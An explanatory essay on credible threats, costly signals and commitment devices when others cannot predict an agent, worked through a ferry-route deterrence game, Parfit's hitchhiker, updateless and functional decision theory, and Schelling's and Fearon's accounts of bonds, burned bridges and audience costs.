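# Costly signals and credible commitment when others cannot predict what one will do

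## Threats and promises from an agent no one can read

In game theory, a threat or a promise is credible when the other side has good reason to expect that the agent will carry it out. Often the other side has no such reason, because carrying it out has some drawback for the agent, who may have nothing left to gain by doing so when the time comes. One remedy is a commitment, an act or state that makes a later choice impossible or at least unattractive to the agent, as when an army burns the bridge behind it. Another is a costly signal, an act burdensome enough to give observers evidence about the agent that its words could not. Both remedies are also relevant to decision theory, the study of rational choice, where philosophers disagree over whether a rational agent should choose each act when the occasion arises or settle on a whole policy beforehand.

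A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might observe. "Resist every attack" and "keep every promise" are policies. An agent can gain a great deal if others believe it follows such a rule, even if following it would hurt the agent when the time came. The hard case is the unreadable agent, whose policy others cannot inspect or predict better than chance. They can rely only on its observed acts and what they know about agents in general.

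Slantchev's lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014) define a threat as a pledge to punish an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward one who goes along with them. A threat burdens its maker only if it fails, because a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out, whereas a promise burdens its maker only if it succeeds. Slantchev points out that in both cases the maker may have no incentive to follow through, and an opponent who sees this will ignore the pledge.

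### The deterrence game

A small game makes the problem exact. A defender holds something of value, and a challenger decides whether to try for a share of it. The defender might be a ferry company with a route to itself, and the challenger a rival considering running a second boat. If the challenger stays out, the defender gets 10 and the challenger gets 0. If the challenger enters, the defender can yield, which gives each of them 4, or fight (a fare war, say), which leaves the defender with 1 and the challenger with −4. The numbers measure how much each player wants each outcome, with any pride or spite already included.

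One solves such a game backwards, from its last move. If the challenger has entered, the defender gets 4 from yielding and 1 from fighting, so it yields. The challenger can work this out before it moves, so it expects 4 from entering and 0 from staying out, and it enters.

This is a poor result for the defender, because a challenger that expected a fight would have compared −4 with 0 and stayed away, leaving the defender with 10. The challenger would not have to be certain of a fight. If it puts the chance of one at *q*, entering brings it 4(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 4 − 8*q* on average, which is negative once *q* exceeds one half. The defender therefore has to convince the challenger that a fight is more likely than not, even though everyone can see that fighting would leave the defender 3 worse off when it has to choose.

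Game theorists can say precisely what is wrong with the threat. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing its own policy while the other's stays the same. The deterrence game has two such equilibria, leaving aside policies that involve chance. In one, the challenger enters and the defender's policy is to yield. In the other, the challenger stays out and the defender's policy is to fight any entrant. The second qualifies on something of a technicality, because with no entrant the defender never has to act on its policy and would gain nothing by changing it.

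Subgame perfection is a stricter standard because it requires the players' policies to form a Nash equilibrium in every self-contained part of the game, including parts that play never reaches. One such part begins after entry, where the payoff is 1 for fighting and 4 for yielding, so only the first pair meets the standard. The idea is Reinhard Selten's, and the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* describes it as a way of excluding "empty threats and promises" to get stronger predictions.

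Some threats remain credible under backward reasoning. Slantchev applies it to a simplified version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States has set up a blockade and the Soviet Union must decide whether to run it. If the Soviets ran it, doing nothing would be so bad for the Americans that they would prefer to fight. The Soviets foresee this and hold back. The threat works because the defender would prefer to carry it out at the last move, which is not true of the defender in the deterrence game.

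### Why saying so does not help

The defender can try announcing, "If you enter, I will fight." Economists call such statements cheap talk when they cost nothing to make, bind no one and cannot be checked. Cheap talk sometimes works. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a worker, Sally, whose employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill and thinks she is equally likely to have high or low ability. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she tells the employer whether it is high or low, and the employer can believe her because a lie would land her in the wrong job.

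If the demanding job instead pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way and the employer will learn nothing from the claim. It has to rely on its earlier guess about her ability. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, it does best to offer the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. A Sally with high ability then gets 0, when the demanding job would have given her 2, because the employer cannot tell her true claim from the same claim made by a less able Sally.

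Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. "I will fight" fails this test, because a defender who intends to yield wants the challenger to believe it just as much as one who intends to fight. For statements about what the speaker plans to do, they add a second test, and call a message self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to do as it said. The threat formally passes this test, though it should not, because Farrell and Rabin equate self-commitment with Nash equilibrium in the game without talk, and "stay out, fight any entrant" is a Nash equilibrium. But they had in mind games in which both sides move at once. In the deterrence game, a challenger that believes the threat stays out, which leaves the defender with nothing to do. A challenger that enters has evidently not believed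 the threat, and the defender still gets 4 from yielding and only 1 from fighting.

In an example that Farrell and Rabin take from Robert Aumann, two hunters each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the one hunting stag gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each wants the other to hunt stag whatever she plans to do herself, so "I will hunt stag" is not self-signaling, and Aumann concluded that saying it makes no difference. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would still do a lot to help the hunters coordinate. They may well be right, because a hunter whose partner believes her gets 9 if she keeps her word and 8 if she breaks it. A defender facing an entrant, by contrast, gains 3 by breaking its word.

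### A defender who would really fight

So far the challenger has known what the defender wants. Suppose instead that defenders come in two types, where a type is a private, fixed fact about an agent that its later choices depend on. The ordinary defender is the one already described. The resolute defender is much more averse to yielding and gets 0 from it, so it prefers to fight once the challenger has entered. Games in which one player doesn't know such a fact about another are called games of incomplete information, and the same Nobel Prize speech credits their analysis to John Harsanyi.

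| Outcome | Ordinary defender | Resolute defender | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Challenger enters, defender yields | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Challenger enters, defender fights | 1 | 1 | −4 |

Suppose one defender in four is resolute, and the challenger knows this share but not which type it faces. Entering then earns the challenger 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 on average. This is more than the 0 it would get by staying out, so it enters, and one time in four the defender fights.

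The resolute defender suffers most when the challenger cannot tell the two types of defender apart. It gets a payoff of 1, when it would have got 10 if the challenger could have seen its type. It means its threat to fight, but ordinary defenders, who outnumber resolute ones three to one, make the same threat. The challenger therefore still puts the chance that it faces a resolute defender at one in four.

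There is reasonable doubt about that last step. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people lie less, and question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. They also read one bargaining experiment as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. So perhaps some ordinary defenders would refuse to bluff, and an announcement would carry a little information. But the challenger stays out only if resolute defenders outnumber ordinary ones among those who announce a fight. With three ordinary defenders to each resolute one, more than two in every three ordinary defenders would have to turn down a lie that carries no penalty and is worth 6 to them. That is imaginable in a village, but it is a lot to expect of rival firms or hostile states.

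### The hitchhiker

In the best-known example involving a promise, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert (*Reasons and Persons*, 1984). He offers the only other driver there, a stranger, a great reward if she drives him home, but he cannot pay until they arrive. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying would be worse for him. He is transparent too, because a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie. The driver sees that he would not pay, so he spends the night in the desert.

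Parfit argues that the man cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though deciding to would get him home. He knows that once he is home he won't want to keep it, and that he never acts against what he wants. Since a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do, he cannot decide to keep it. To get the ride, he would have to be a different sort of man, one who keeps promises even when doing so leaves him worse off.

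Yudkowsky and Soares assign numbers to the story in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The man owes $1,000 on arrival, being left to die is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000, and the driver, who cannot enforce payment, detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. If this means that she judges honest and dishonest men correctly 99 times in 100, and she gives a lift only to those she judges honest, then a man who would pay ends up on average $989,010 better off than one who is left behind, compared with $10,000 for a man who would not pay. Policy selection, which means choosing a whole rule by its expected result, therefore favours paying.

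The advantage of paying comes entirely from the driver's ability to predict whether the stranded man will pay. Even a slight ability is enough, since with these stakes paying is the better policy once her accuracy passes about 50.03 percent. At exactly 50 percent, it is worse by $500. A driver whose predictions are no better than a coin toss has no reason to use them, and should instead consider how often stranded men in general pay once they get home. If the trip costs her $200 in time and fuel, she should stop only if she thinks more than one in five will pay.

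When the driver cannot read the man at the roadside, his character has no effect on whether she rescues him. If she expects stranded men to break their promises, both trustworthy and untrustworthy men die. If she expects them to keep their promises, both get home, but the trustworthy man is $1,000 poorer. Parfit's conclusion that the man would have been better off trustworthy is correct for the man he describes, but it depends on the driver being able to tell from his blush that he is lying.

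### What others can go by

Others can form beliefs about an agent's policy by inspecting or predicting the agent itself, by watching what it does, or by knowing what agents like it usually do. The perfect driver uses inspection. When others cannot predict an agent, they lose inspection, but they can still watch what the agent does and draw on what they know about similar agents.

A challenger can often predict what a defender will do from general knowledge, without reading anyone's mind. The challenger that solved the deterrence game backwards knew what ordinary defenders want and assumed that they act on it. The drawback is that a challenger relying on such knowledge treats every member of a group alike, and a single member can do almost nothing about it. If six defenders in ten were resolute, entering would give the challenger an average payoff of -0.8, so it would stay out, and the ordinary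 defenders would receive their 10 because other defenders were resolute. With one in four resolute, the challenger enters even against a resolute defender, because most of the others would give in.

That leaves the agent's own acts. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes bargaining as a situation in which adversaries "watch and interpret each other's behavior", each acting with a view to the expectations he creates. In the deterrence game as it stands, the challenger moves first, so it has no behavior by the defender to watch. If a threat works, the challenger stays out and never learns whether the defender meant it, whereas a driver who takes a man home does find out whether he pays. The defender therefore has to do something before the challenger decides. The same arithmetic applies to this act as to announcements. If every resolute defender performs it, the challenger will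 stay out only if fewer than one in three ordinary defenders perform it too, and an ordinary defender who abstains gives up the chance of raising its payoff from 4 to 10.

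## What selecting a policy means when no one can predict it

Fighting is a mistake for the defender once a challenger has entered, but "fight any entrant" looks like an excellent rule to adopt at the start. Some decision theorists hold that a rational agent should always choose its policy from that earlier standpoint. Whether this helps the defender depends on how its choice of policy could affect what the challenger does.

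### Choosing without updating

Wei Dai (2009) gave the idea its best-known form in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which described what people later called updateless decision theory. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, which receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data and has to return an output. A conventional agent would first revise its beliefs, dropping every possibility that the input rules out, and then choose the best action given what remained. Dai's algorithm skips that revision and considers what would follow, across every way the world might have gone, from its being an algorithm that returns this output to this input. It includes cases in which the input never arrives, because someone in those cases may be acting on a prediction of what the algorithm would have done if it had.

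McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule out exactly. Let *E* be a complete history of everything the algorithm cares about, and *U*(*E*) the value it places on that history. Let *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) be the probability that *E* would come about if the algorithm returned output *Y* on receiving input *X*. When the algorithm receives *X*, it returns the *Y* for which this sum is largest:

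EU(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) *U*(*E*), taken over all histories *E*.

The function *M* represents what Dai calls mathematical intuition, meaning whatever ability the algorithm has to judge the consequences of its own output. Dai leaves open how it works.

His first example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, a predictor asks the agent for the $100. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this refuses, because it now sees only a request for $100. Dai's algorithm still includes the histories where the coin lands tails in its sum. If the predictor never errs, an agent that pays ends up with $5,050 on average and one that refuses ends up with $100, so the algorithm pays.

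Dai adds that the algorithm has to work out how accurate the predictor is, because paying is better only if it makes a favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. With his numbers, and a predictor that is equally good at recognising payers and refusers, the accuracy has to exceed 50.5 percent. At 50 percent, the payer ends up $50 poorer on average than the refuser, so the algorithm doesn't pay. The algorithm therefore pays when a prediction that affects its payoff depends on whether it would pay, not just because it ignores the evidence of the coin.

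### Choosing the whole mapping

Dai later found a fault in this first version, which he renamed UDT1. It compares outputs only for the input it has received, so its outputs for different inputs may not fit together. Suppose UDT1 runs in two rooms. One run receives the input 1, the other receives 2, and each must return A or B. Each run earns $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Returning A for 1 and B for 2 would earn the full $20, and so would the reverse, but nothing in UDT1 makes both runs follow the same solution, so both may return A.

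The rule can also settle on a worse answer even when there is only one best answer. Suppose an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20. It gets paid only if it would have made the same choice if the coin had landed the other way. If it expects that it would have taken $10 in the other case, it does best to take $10 in this one. The expectation is then self-fulfilling, and the agent never gets the $20.

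The corrected version, UDT1.1, chooses all its answers together. As McAllister sets it out, the algorithm considers every mapping *f* that assigns an output to each possible input. *M*(*f*, *E*) is now the probability that history *E* would come about if the algorithm implemented *f*, and the algorithm looks for the mapping with the largest value of

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*).

In exact policy selection, an agent searches for a mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, then returns *f*(*X*) when an input *X* arrives. The search doesn't depend on the input, so the runs in the two rooms find the same mapping, provided they break ties in the same way, and give different answers because their inputs differ. The agent with the coin compares "always take $20" directly with "always take $10" and gets its $20.

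The two versions agree in the deterrence game because the defender acts in only one situation, after entry. They can differ once the defender also has an earlier move, such as a costly act, that has to fit with its later reply.

Functional and causal decision theory, like updateless decision theory, can be formulated so that agents choose policies. Functional decision theory tells an agent to ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best result, counting the effect on anyone whose behaviour depends on that output, including anyone who predicts it. The equations in *Functional Decision Theory* compare single actions, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies. They add that the difference matters in certain problems with several agents, but not in any the paper discusses. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best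 procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based version of causal decision theory, the view that an agent should weigh its options by what they would cause.

A policy in these theories is a strategy in the game theorist's sense, but the theories differ from ordinary game theory in what they allow to vary with it. A game theorist looking for a Nash equilibrium compares the defender's strategies while holding the challenger's fixed. "Fight" then never does better than "yield", because it does equally well if the challenger stays out and worse if the challenger enters. Updateless reasoning can give a different result only if the defender has reason to think that the challenger's move would vary with the defender's policy.

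### A challenger that predicts

Suppose the challenger predicts the defender's policy before deciding whether to enter. The prediction is correct with probability *p*, whichever policy the defender has. The challenger stays out if it predicts a fight and enters if it predicts that the defender will yield.

A defender whose policy is to fight gets 10 when the prediction is right, which happens with probability *p*, and 1 when it is wrong. Its average is 10*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. A defender whose policy is to yield gets 4 when the prediction is right, but 10 when it is wrong, because the challenger mistakes it for a fighter and stays away. Its average is 4*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 6*p*. The averages are equal when *p* is 0.6, and fighting is the better policy only when *p* is higher.

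| Chance that the prediction is right | Average for "fight" | Average for "yield" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 |

The threshold can be restated without mentioning predictions. Compared with being left alone, a defender loses 9 per entry by fighting and 6 by yielding. Fighting is therefore the better policy only if it makes entry more than a third less likely than yielding does. At an accuracy of 0.6, entry occurs 40 percent of the time under a policy of fighting and 60 percent under a policy of yielding, a reduction of exactly one third.

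The threshold rises with the damage a fight would do. If fighting left the defender with −20 instead of 1, each entry would lower a fighter's payoff by 30, and the prediction would have to be right more than five times in six before fighting became the better policy. As the payoff from fighting climbs towards the 4 from yielding, the threshold falls towards one half, but it stays above one half as long as fighting is worse than yielding after entry. So for a defender that would rather yield after entry, fighting can be the better policy only if the challenger predicts it better than chance. With the original payoffs and a challenger that predicts no better than a coin toss, yielding averages 7 and fighting averages 5.5.

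All this assumes that the challenger acts on its predictions, and a sensible challenger might not. Suppose that one defender in four has the policy of fighting, as in the earlier mixture of types, and that predictions are right 70 percent of the time. Out of 200 defenders, 50 would fight, and the challenger correctly identifies 35 of them. It also wrongly expects 45 of the other 150 to fight. Fewer than half of the 80 defenders it expects to fight would do so, so it does better to enter against all of them. It has reason to act on its predictions only if they are right more than 75 percent of the time. A defender facing this challenger gains nothing from being predictable with 70 percent accuracy, even though 70 percent is well above 0.6.

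### When the reply depends only on acts

Work on updateless decision theory describes a world with predictors by letting the probability of each observation depend on the earlier observations and on the agent's whole policy, including what the policy prescribes for situations that never arise. An ordinary environment is the special case in which the policy affects this probability only through the acts the agent has already performed. Any two policies that have produced the same acts after the same observations then face the same probabilities for the next observation.

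Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives an example that does not reduce in this way. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a visible $1,000 as well as a closed box, and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000. In one of Demski's variants, she fills the box if she thinks the agent will leave the $1,000 with a probability of at least 95 percent, so the best policy is to leave it with a probability just above 95 percent. No single act could show her that probability, because the agent either takes the money or leaves it. She has to learn the probability from the policy itself, and Demski's solution requires that she can simulate the computation that selects the policy.

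Similarly, a defender whose mind the challenger could read would only need to be slightly more likely to fight than to yield, because the challenger stays out once the chance of a fight exceeds one half.

The unreadable defender faces an ordinary environment, because the challenger decides before the defender has done anything and can't tell which policy it has. The challenger enters with some probability *e*, which depends on what it believes about defenders in general. The expected payoff is 10 − 9*e* for a policy of fighting and 10 − 6*e* for a policy of yielding. Yielding is better by 3*e*, and resolving to fight, however firmly, doesn't change *e*.

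Now suppose that the defender can pay 2 in public, perhaps by repainting the whole fleet, before the challenger decides. Suppose also that the payment changes neither player's later payoffs and that the probability of entry after it is *e*. "Pay, then fight" earns 8 − 9*e*, and "pay, then yield" earns 8 − 6*e*. The two policies look identical to the challenger when it decides, so any hesitation the new paint causes is the same under both, and planning to fight does nothing to reduce the chance of entry. The payment may still be worth making. If it reduces the chance of entry from certainty to one third, a defender that yields gets 6 on average instead of 4.

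The point holds generally. Let *s* be the acts that the other side sees before it replies, *r* its reply, and *u*(*r*) what the agent will do after each reply. If the probability of each reply depends on *s* alone, the expected value of the whole policy is

V(*s*, *u*) = Σ P(*r* | *s*) *U*(*s*, *r*, *u*(*r*)), taken over all replies *r*.

The agent's later acts appear in the *U* terms but not in the probabilities. So for any given *s*, it does best to choose the act worth most in the situation after each reply. It can then compare opening acts, knowing what it would do after each. This is the same backward reasoning used to solve the deterrence game, so selecting a policy and choosing act by act lead to the same behaviour.

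Refusing to update doesn't change the defender's choice here either. An updateless defender facing an entrant still counts the histories in which no one entered, but those are worth 10 under both policies, so they cancel out. If the chance of entry was 20 percent, the updateless defender finds yielding better by 0.6 and an ordinary reasoner finds it better by 3, so both yield.

The result agrees with *Functional Decision Theory*, which compares its own theory with the two standard ones, causal and evidential decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. The paper reports that all three theories give the same advice whenever everything correlated with an agent's act is correlated with it because the act caused it. This condition holds for a challenger that responds only to what it has seen, but it fails for predictors,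 because a prediction is correlated with the act even though it comes first.

An unreadable agent cannot rely on one of the arguments in *Functional Decision Theory*, because the argument requires others to predict what the agent will do. The paper argues that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. It counts it as an advantage that its agents can do without the resources and "peculiar rituals" needed to bind themselves. Suppose an unreadable defender could flip a hidden switch that forced it to fight any entrant. Challengers would not know about the switch, so they would be just as likely to enter, and the defender would lose 3 each time one did. Flipping the switch would be foolish, so the defender has no reason to behave as though it had. A switch in full view of the challenger might be well worth flipping,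 but the defender would then be using the kind of ritual that the paper's agents are supposed to do without.

A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a similar difficulty. Two people each design an AI, and the AIs play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code. In this game, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. The commenter reasons that designers who would themselves defect in such a game should build AIs that defect, even if this means adding an exception to an updateless algorithm. To avoid such exceptions, the commenter suggests that the AI should return whatever its designer would have entered for that input in an ideal table of answers. Such an AI would pay in the counterfactual mugging, where a predictor is examining it, and defect against an opponent that cannot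 examine it.

The same commenter admits to still being confused, and there is a real difficulty related to this. The argument so far has treated the challenger's general knowledge of defenders as fixed. But suppose that many defenders reason in exactly the same way and that the challenger knows how such reasoning turns out. One defender in four is resolute and fights in any case. If more than a third of the ordinary defenders shared a single decision procedure, and it led them to fight, most defenders would fight. The challenger would then stay out, and everyone using the procedure would get 10. A functional decision theorist would count this in favour of fighting, because the challenger's expectation would depend on the output of the shared procedure.

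The objection succeeds against a careless statement of the argument, which assumes that the challenger's general knowledge does not depend on the choice the defender is now making. That assumption is safe for a ferry company whose rivals have never studied how it makes decisions and whose peers all operate differently. It would be unsafe for a large population of identical reasoners, but they would hardly count as unreadable, since a challenger that understood their common procedure could predict each of them. Barnett, who bases his case for policy-based theories on predictors and simulations, similarly thinks they matter in practice mainly for AI systems, which are far more likely than people to have copies that reason as they do and source code that others can inspect.

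### Threats that no one tests

Yielding has an advantage of 3*e*, but if no challenger ever enters, *e* is zero and both policies earn exactly 10. An ordinary defender might be in this position if most defenders were resolute. Its expected payoff would be the same whether it planned to yield or to burn its own boats in the harbour rather than share the route. Policy selection by itself therefore gives no reason to reject an empty threat that no one will test, even though subgame perfection rules it out.

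Any chance of entry that doesn't depend on the policy breaks the tie. Suppose one challenger in a hundred enters regardless, having misjudged the odds or never heard of the danger. "Fight" now earns 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91, and "yield" earns 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 4 = 9.94. Game theorists test equilibria in much the same way, by supposing that players sometimes make mistakes and asking which strategies would still be sensible.

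When challengers cannot tell whether a defender plans to fight or yield, 1 percent of them enter either way, so the threat is not the reason entry is rare. Fighting would be the better policy if challengers could tell the two kinds of defender apart, even slightly, and more than 1.5 percent of them entered against a defender that planned to yield. If 2 percent entered, that defender would average 9.88.

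Still, a margin of 0.03 is a weak reason to yield. If the chance of entry were one in a million, the margin would shrink to 0.000003, and even a slight convenience in having a simple rule of fighting would outweigh it. So policy selection recommends that an unreadable agent yield if it might be tested, but the recommendation is only as strong as the chance of a test. There is a separate dispute about whether an agent that has settled on fighting anyway should follow through when a challenger enters. *Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* treats this as a question of cooperating with one's past self.

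An unreadable defender cannot deter anyone by resolve alone, so a costly act has to help in some other way. It could change later payoffs. Lowering the value of yielding by more than 3 would make the ordinary defender prefer to fight, and a challenger that saw the arrangement could work this out without reading the defender's mind. The act could also carry information, if resolute defenders are more willing to perform it than ordinary ones and the challenger knows this. When other challengers are watching and have yet to decide, fighting an entrant is itself an act they can see.

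## Acts that make backing down expensive

Suppose the ferry company deposits money with the harbour board, which keeps it if the company fails to cut its fares within a week of a rival's first sailing. This bond is a contingent cost, one that an agent arranges now and pays only if it later backs down. It suits an agent whose behaviour others cannot otherwise predict, because the rival needs to know only the terms of the bond and what the company wants.

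Let *a* be the size of the penalty for yielding. If a challenger enters, an ordinary defender that has accepted the penalty gets 4 − *a* from yielding and 1 from fighting, so it prefers to fight when *a* exceeds 3. With a penalty that large, the challenger stays out, and the defender gets 10 without incurring the penalty.

A resolute defender would have fought anyway, so the challenger now faces a fight whichever type of defender it meets. It no longer matters that only one defender in four is resolute.

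Raising the penalty further above 3 does not lower the defender's payoff, since it would fight rather than pay. Facing an entrant, it gets 1 whether the bond is 3.5 or 350. A wide margin makes sense if rivals are unsure how much the defender dislikes a fare war. If they suspect that fighting would leave it with −2 instead of 1, the bond has to exceed 6 to convince them. A wide margin is dangerous if the defender might be unable to fight, say because its boat is in dry dock, since it would then lose the whole bond.

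The penalty doesn't have to deter every challenger. If a fraction *e* of them enter anyway, an ordinary defender that has committed averages 10 − 9*e*. Without the commitment, every challenger enters and the defender gets 4. The commitment is therefore worth making as long as fewer than two thirds of challengers enter.

### Schelling's devices

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains the bond with the case of a man buying a house. He values the house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000, but the seller knows his valuation and has no reason to think he would walk away at $18,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $18,000 would now cost him $23,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller sees the contract and can take $16,000 or look for another buyer. Any forfeit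 above $4,000 would have worked, because $4,000 is the most the buyer could gain by giving in.

This arrangement is weak because the third party can cancel it. He collects nothing if the buyer holds out, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. A rival ferry operator could approach the harbour board in the same way after launching its boat. The board gets nothing if the company fights, so it would accept even a small payment, and the company would give in once released from its bond. A rival that expects this will enter. Schelling suggests making bets with many people, so that buying them all out costs too much. He also imagines firms that hold such contracts for a living and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

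Destroying one's means of retreat involves no third party who could be paid off. The other side can see the destruction, and yielding has become impossible, or at least as expensive as building a new bridge. Slantchev gives a numerical example of a crisis between two states. If neither escalates, each gets 0. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both escalate, each gets −5. In the equilibrium he considers the most reasonable prediction, each state escalates one time in five and averages −0.2. If one state can first destroy its own option of backing down, the other must choose between backing down for −1 and escalating for −5. It backs down, and the committed state gets 1.

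An opponent can undo this kind of commitment by supplying another way out. Slantchev advises burning one's own bridges while building plenty for the enemy, and thinks the Trojans of the *Iliad* were wrong to keep trying to burn the invading Greeks' ships, which would have left the Greeks no choice but to stay and fight.

A party can also commit itself by delegating the decision to someone else. The house buyer might send an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to pay no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller can see both constraints, he knows that no one he can talk to has the power to concede. The commitment holds only while it is visibly difficult for the principal to change the instructions or replace the agent. Delegation can also work because the agent has its own interest in standing firm. Schelling observes that an insurance company can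 threaten a lawsuit more effectively than a motorist can, because it has to protect its reputation for dealing with later accidents.

A machine is the most rigid agent, and its rigidity is dangerous. Slantchev points out that a warning system sensitive enough to detect a real attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. During the Cold War the United States kept some nuclear bombers in the air at all times. To prevent an accidental war, it had them fly to fixed points outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received an explicit order to attack. That was surely wise, but someone still had to decide to attack, and automatic retaliation would have removed that decision.

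The ferry owner could also cut off communication by going to sea for a month without a radio, after ordering the crew to start a fare war if a rival appears. Yielding would still be worth as much to the owner, but no one could reach him to propose it. According to Schelling, someone known to be unable to receive messages has a further advantage, because others cannot deter him from making a commitment by announcing their own first. The arrangement fails if anyone restores contact, and the rival has good reason to try.

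Negotiators can also commit themselves by staking their reputations in public, which doesn't require anyone to hold a bond or anything to be destroyed. In Schelling's example, union officials who want a wage of $2 expect the employer to offer $1.60. They persuade their members that the employer could pay $2, and perhaps that any negotiator who fails to get close to it is incompetent. The employer sees that the members are aroused and that the officials would lose their positions if they settled for much less. This works only if the members know both the original demand and the final settlement. It would fail if the settlement were made up partly of fringe benefits that no one could convert into a wage. The employer can also help the officials retreat by interpreting their demand in a way that the smaller offer satisfies.

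The same danger affects any penalty with vague terms. Once a challenger has entered, both sides would like the defender to find a way out of its threat, so a challenger that notices a loophole will expect the defender to use it. Schelling therefore recommends tying a threat to visible acts and leaving as little as possible to judgment. But a precise threat is vulnerable to what Slantchev calls salami tactics, in which the opponent advances in steps too small to trigger the response. A rival might run an excursion boat on Sundays, then add Saturdays, without ever making what the harbour board would recognise as a first sailing.

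### A penalty that is too small

Now suppose the harbour board will accept only a bond of 2. An ordinary defender that posts it gets 2 from yielding and 1 from fighting, so it still yields. A resolute defender gets −2 from yielding and 1 from fighting, so it still fights. The bond doesn't change what either type does after entry, but only an ordinary defender risks losing it.

If only resolute defenders posted the bond, the challenger would stay out whenever it saw one, so every ordinary defender would want to post one too, to get 10 instead of 4. But if they all did, the challenger would learn nothing from the bond and would enter, leaving ordinary defenders with 2 when they could have had 4. In the equilibrium in which defenders use the bond, resolute defenders always post it, ordinary defenders sometimes post it as a bluff, and the challenger sometimes enters anyway.

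Ordinary defenders must bluff just often enough to make the challenger indifferent between entering and staying out. The challenger is indifferent when the chance of a fight is one half. Out of twelve defenders, three are resolute and post the bond, so three of the nine ordinary defenders must post it too. An ordinary defender therefore bluffs one time in three.

The challenger must also enter just often enough to leave the ordinary defender indifferent between posting a bond and not posting one. If the ordinary defender posts no bond, the challenger recognises it as ordinary and enters, and the defender gets 4. If it posts a bond and the challenger enters with probability *e*, the defender gets an average of 10(1 − *e*) + 2*e*, or 10 − 8*e*. This equals 4 when *e* is three quarters. The resolute defender therefore gets 10 one time in four and 1 three times in four, an average of 3.25.

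That is better than the 1 it would get if no one could post a bond. Only the resolute defender gains. Ordinary defenders still average 4, and the challenger still averages 2 overall, with an average of 0 against the half of defenders that post the bond and 4 against the rest.

For any penalty *a* below 3, the same calculation shows that a challenger who has seen the defender accept the penalty enters with probability 6/(6 + *a*). Ordinary defenders bluff one time in three at every such penalty, because that rate depends only on the challenger's payoffs and the share of resolute defenders.

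| Penalty | Entry after the challenger sees it | Resolute defender's average | Ordinary defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 percent | 2.29 | 4 |
| 2 | 75 percent | 3.25 | 4 |
| 2.9 | 67 percent | 3.93 | 4 |
| More than 3 | None | 10 | 10 |

The jump at 3 is large. A penalty below 3 only gives the challenger evidence about the defender's type, and that evidence is rather weak because half of the defenders who accept the penalty are bluffing. The challenger no longer needs evidence about the type once the penalty is above 3.

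### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) compares two ways a leader can show other states how much an interest abroad matters to him. He can tie his hands by creating audience costs, a penalty he will suffer at home if he makes a threat and doesn't follow through. Or he can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, which in Fearon's model is expensive at once but doesn't affect whether he would later rather fight or give way. Only the leader knows how much is at stake for him, and he chooses how large a signal to send. The other state sees the signal and decides whether to challenge him. If it does, he fights or gives way.

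Fearon finds that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. For tied hands, the deterrence game shows why when the defender can choose the size of its bond. If the defender posted a bond of 4 instead of 2, both types would fight, so the challenger would stay out whatever it believed about the defender's type, and the defender would get 10. Neither type would therefore choose a bond of 2, so bluffing with a bond that size occurs only if the defender cannot post a larger one.

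He also finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. The deterrence game gives the same result if one challenger in ten wants the route so badly that it enters regardless of the defender's signal. With a penalty above 3, both types of defender commit themselves and the other nine challengers stay out. The defender averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, and one case in ten ends in a fight.

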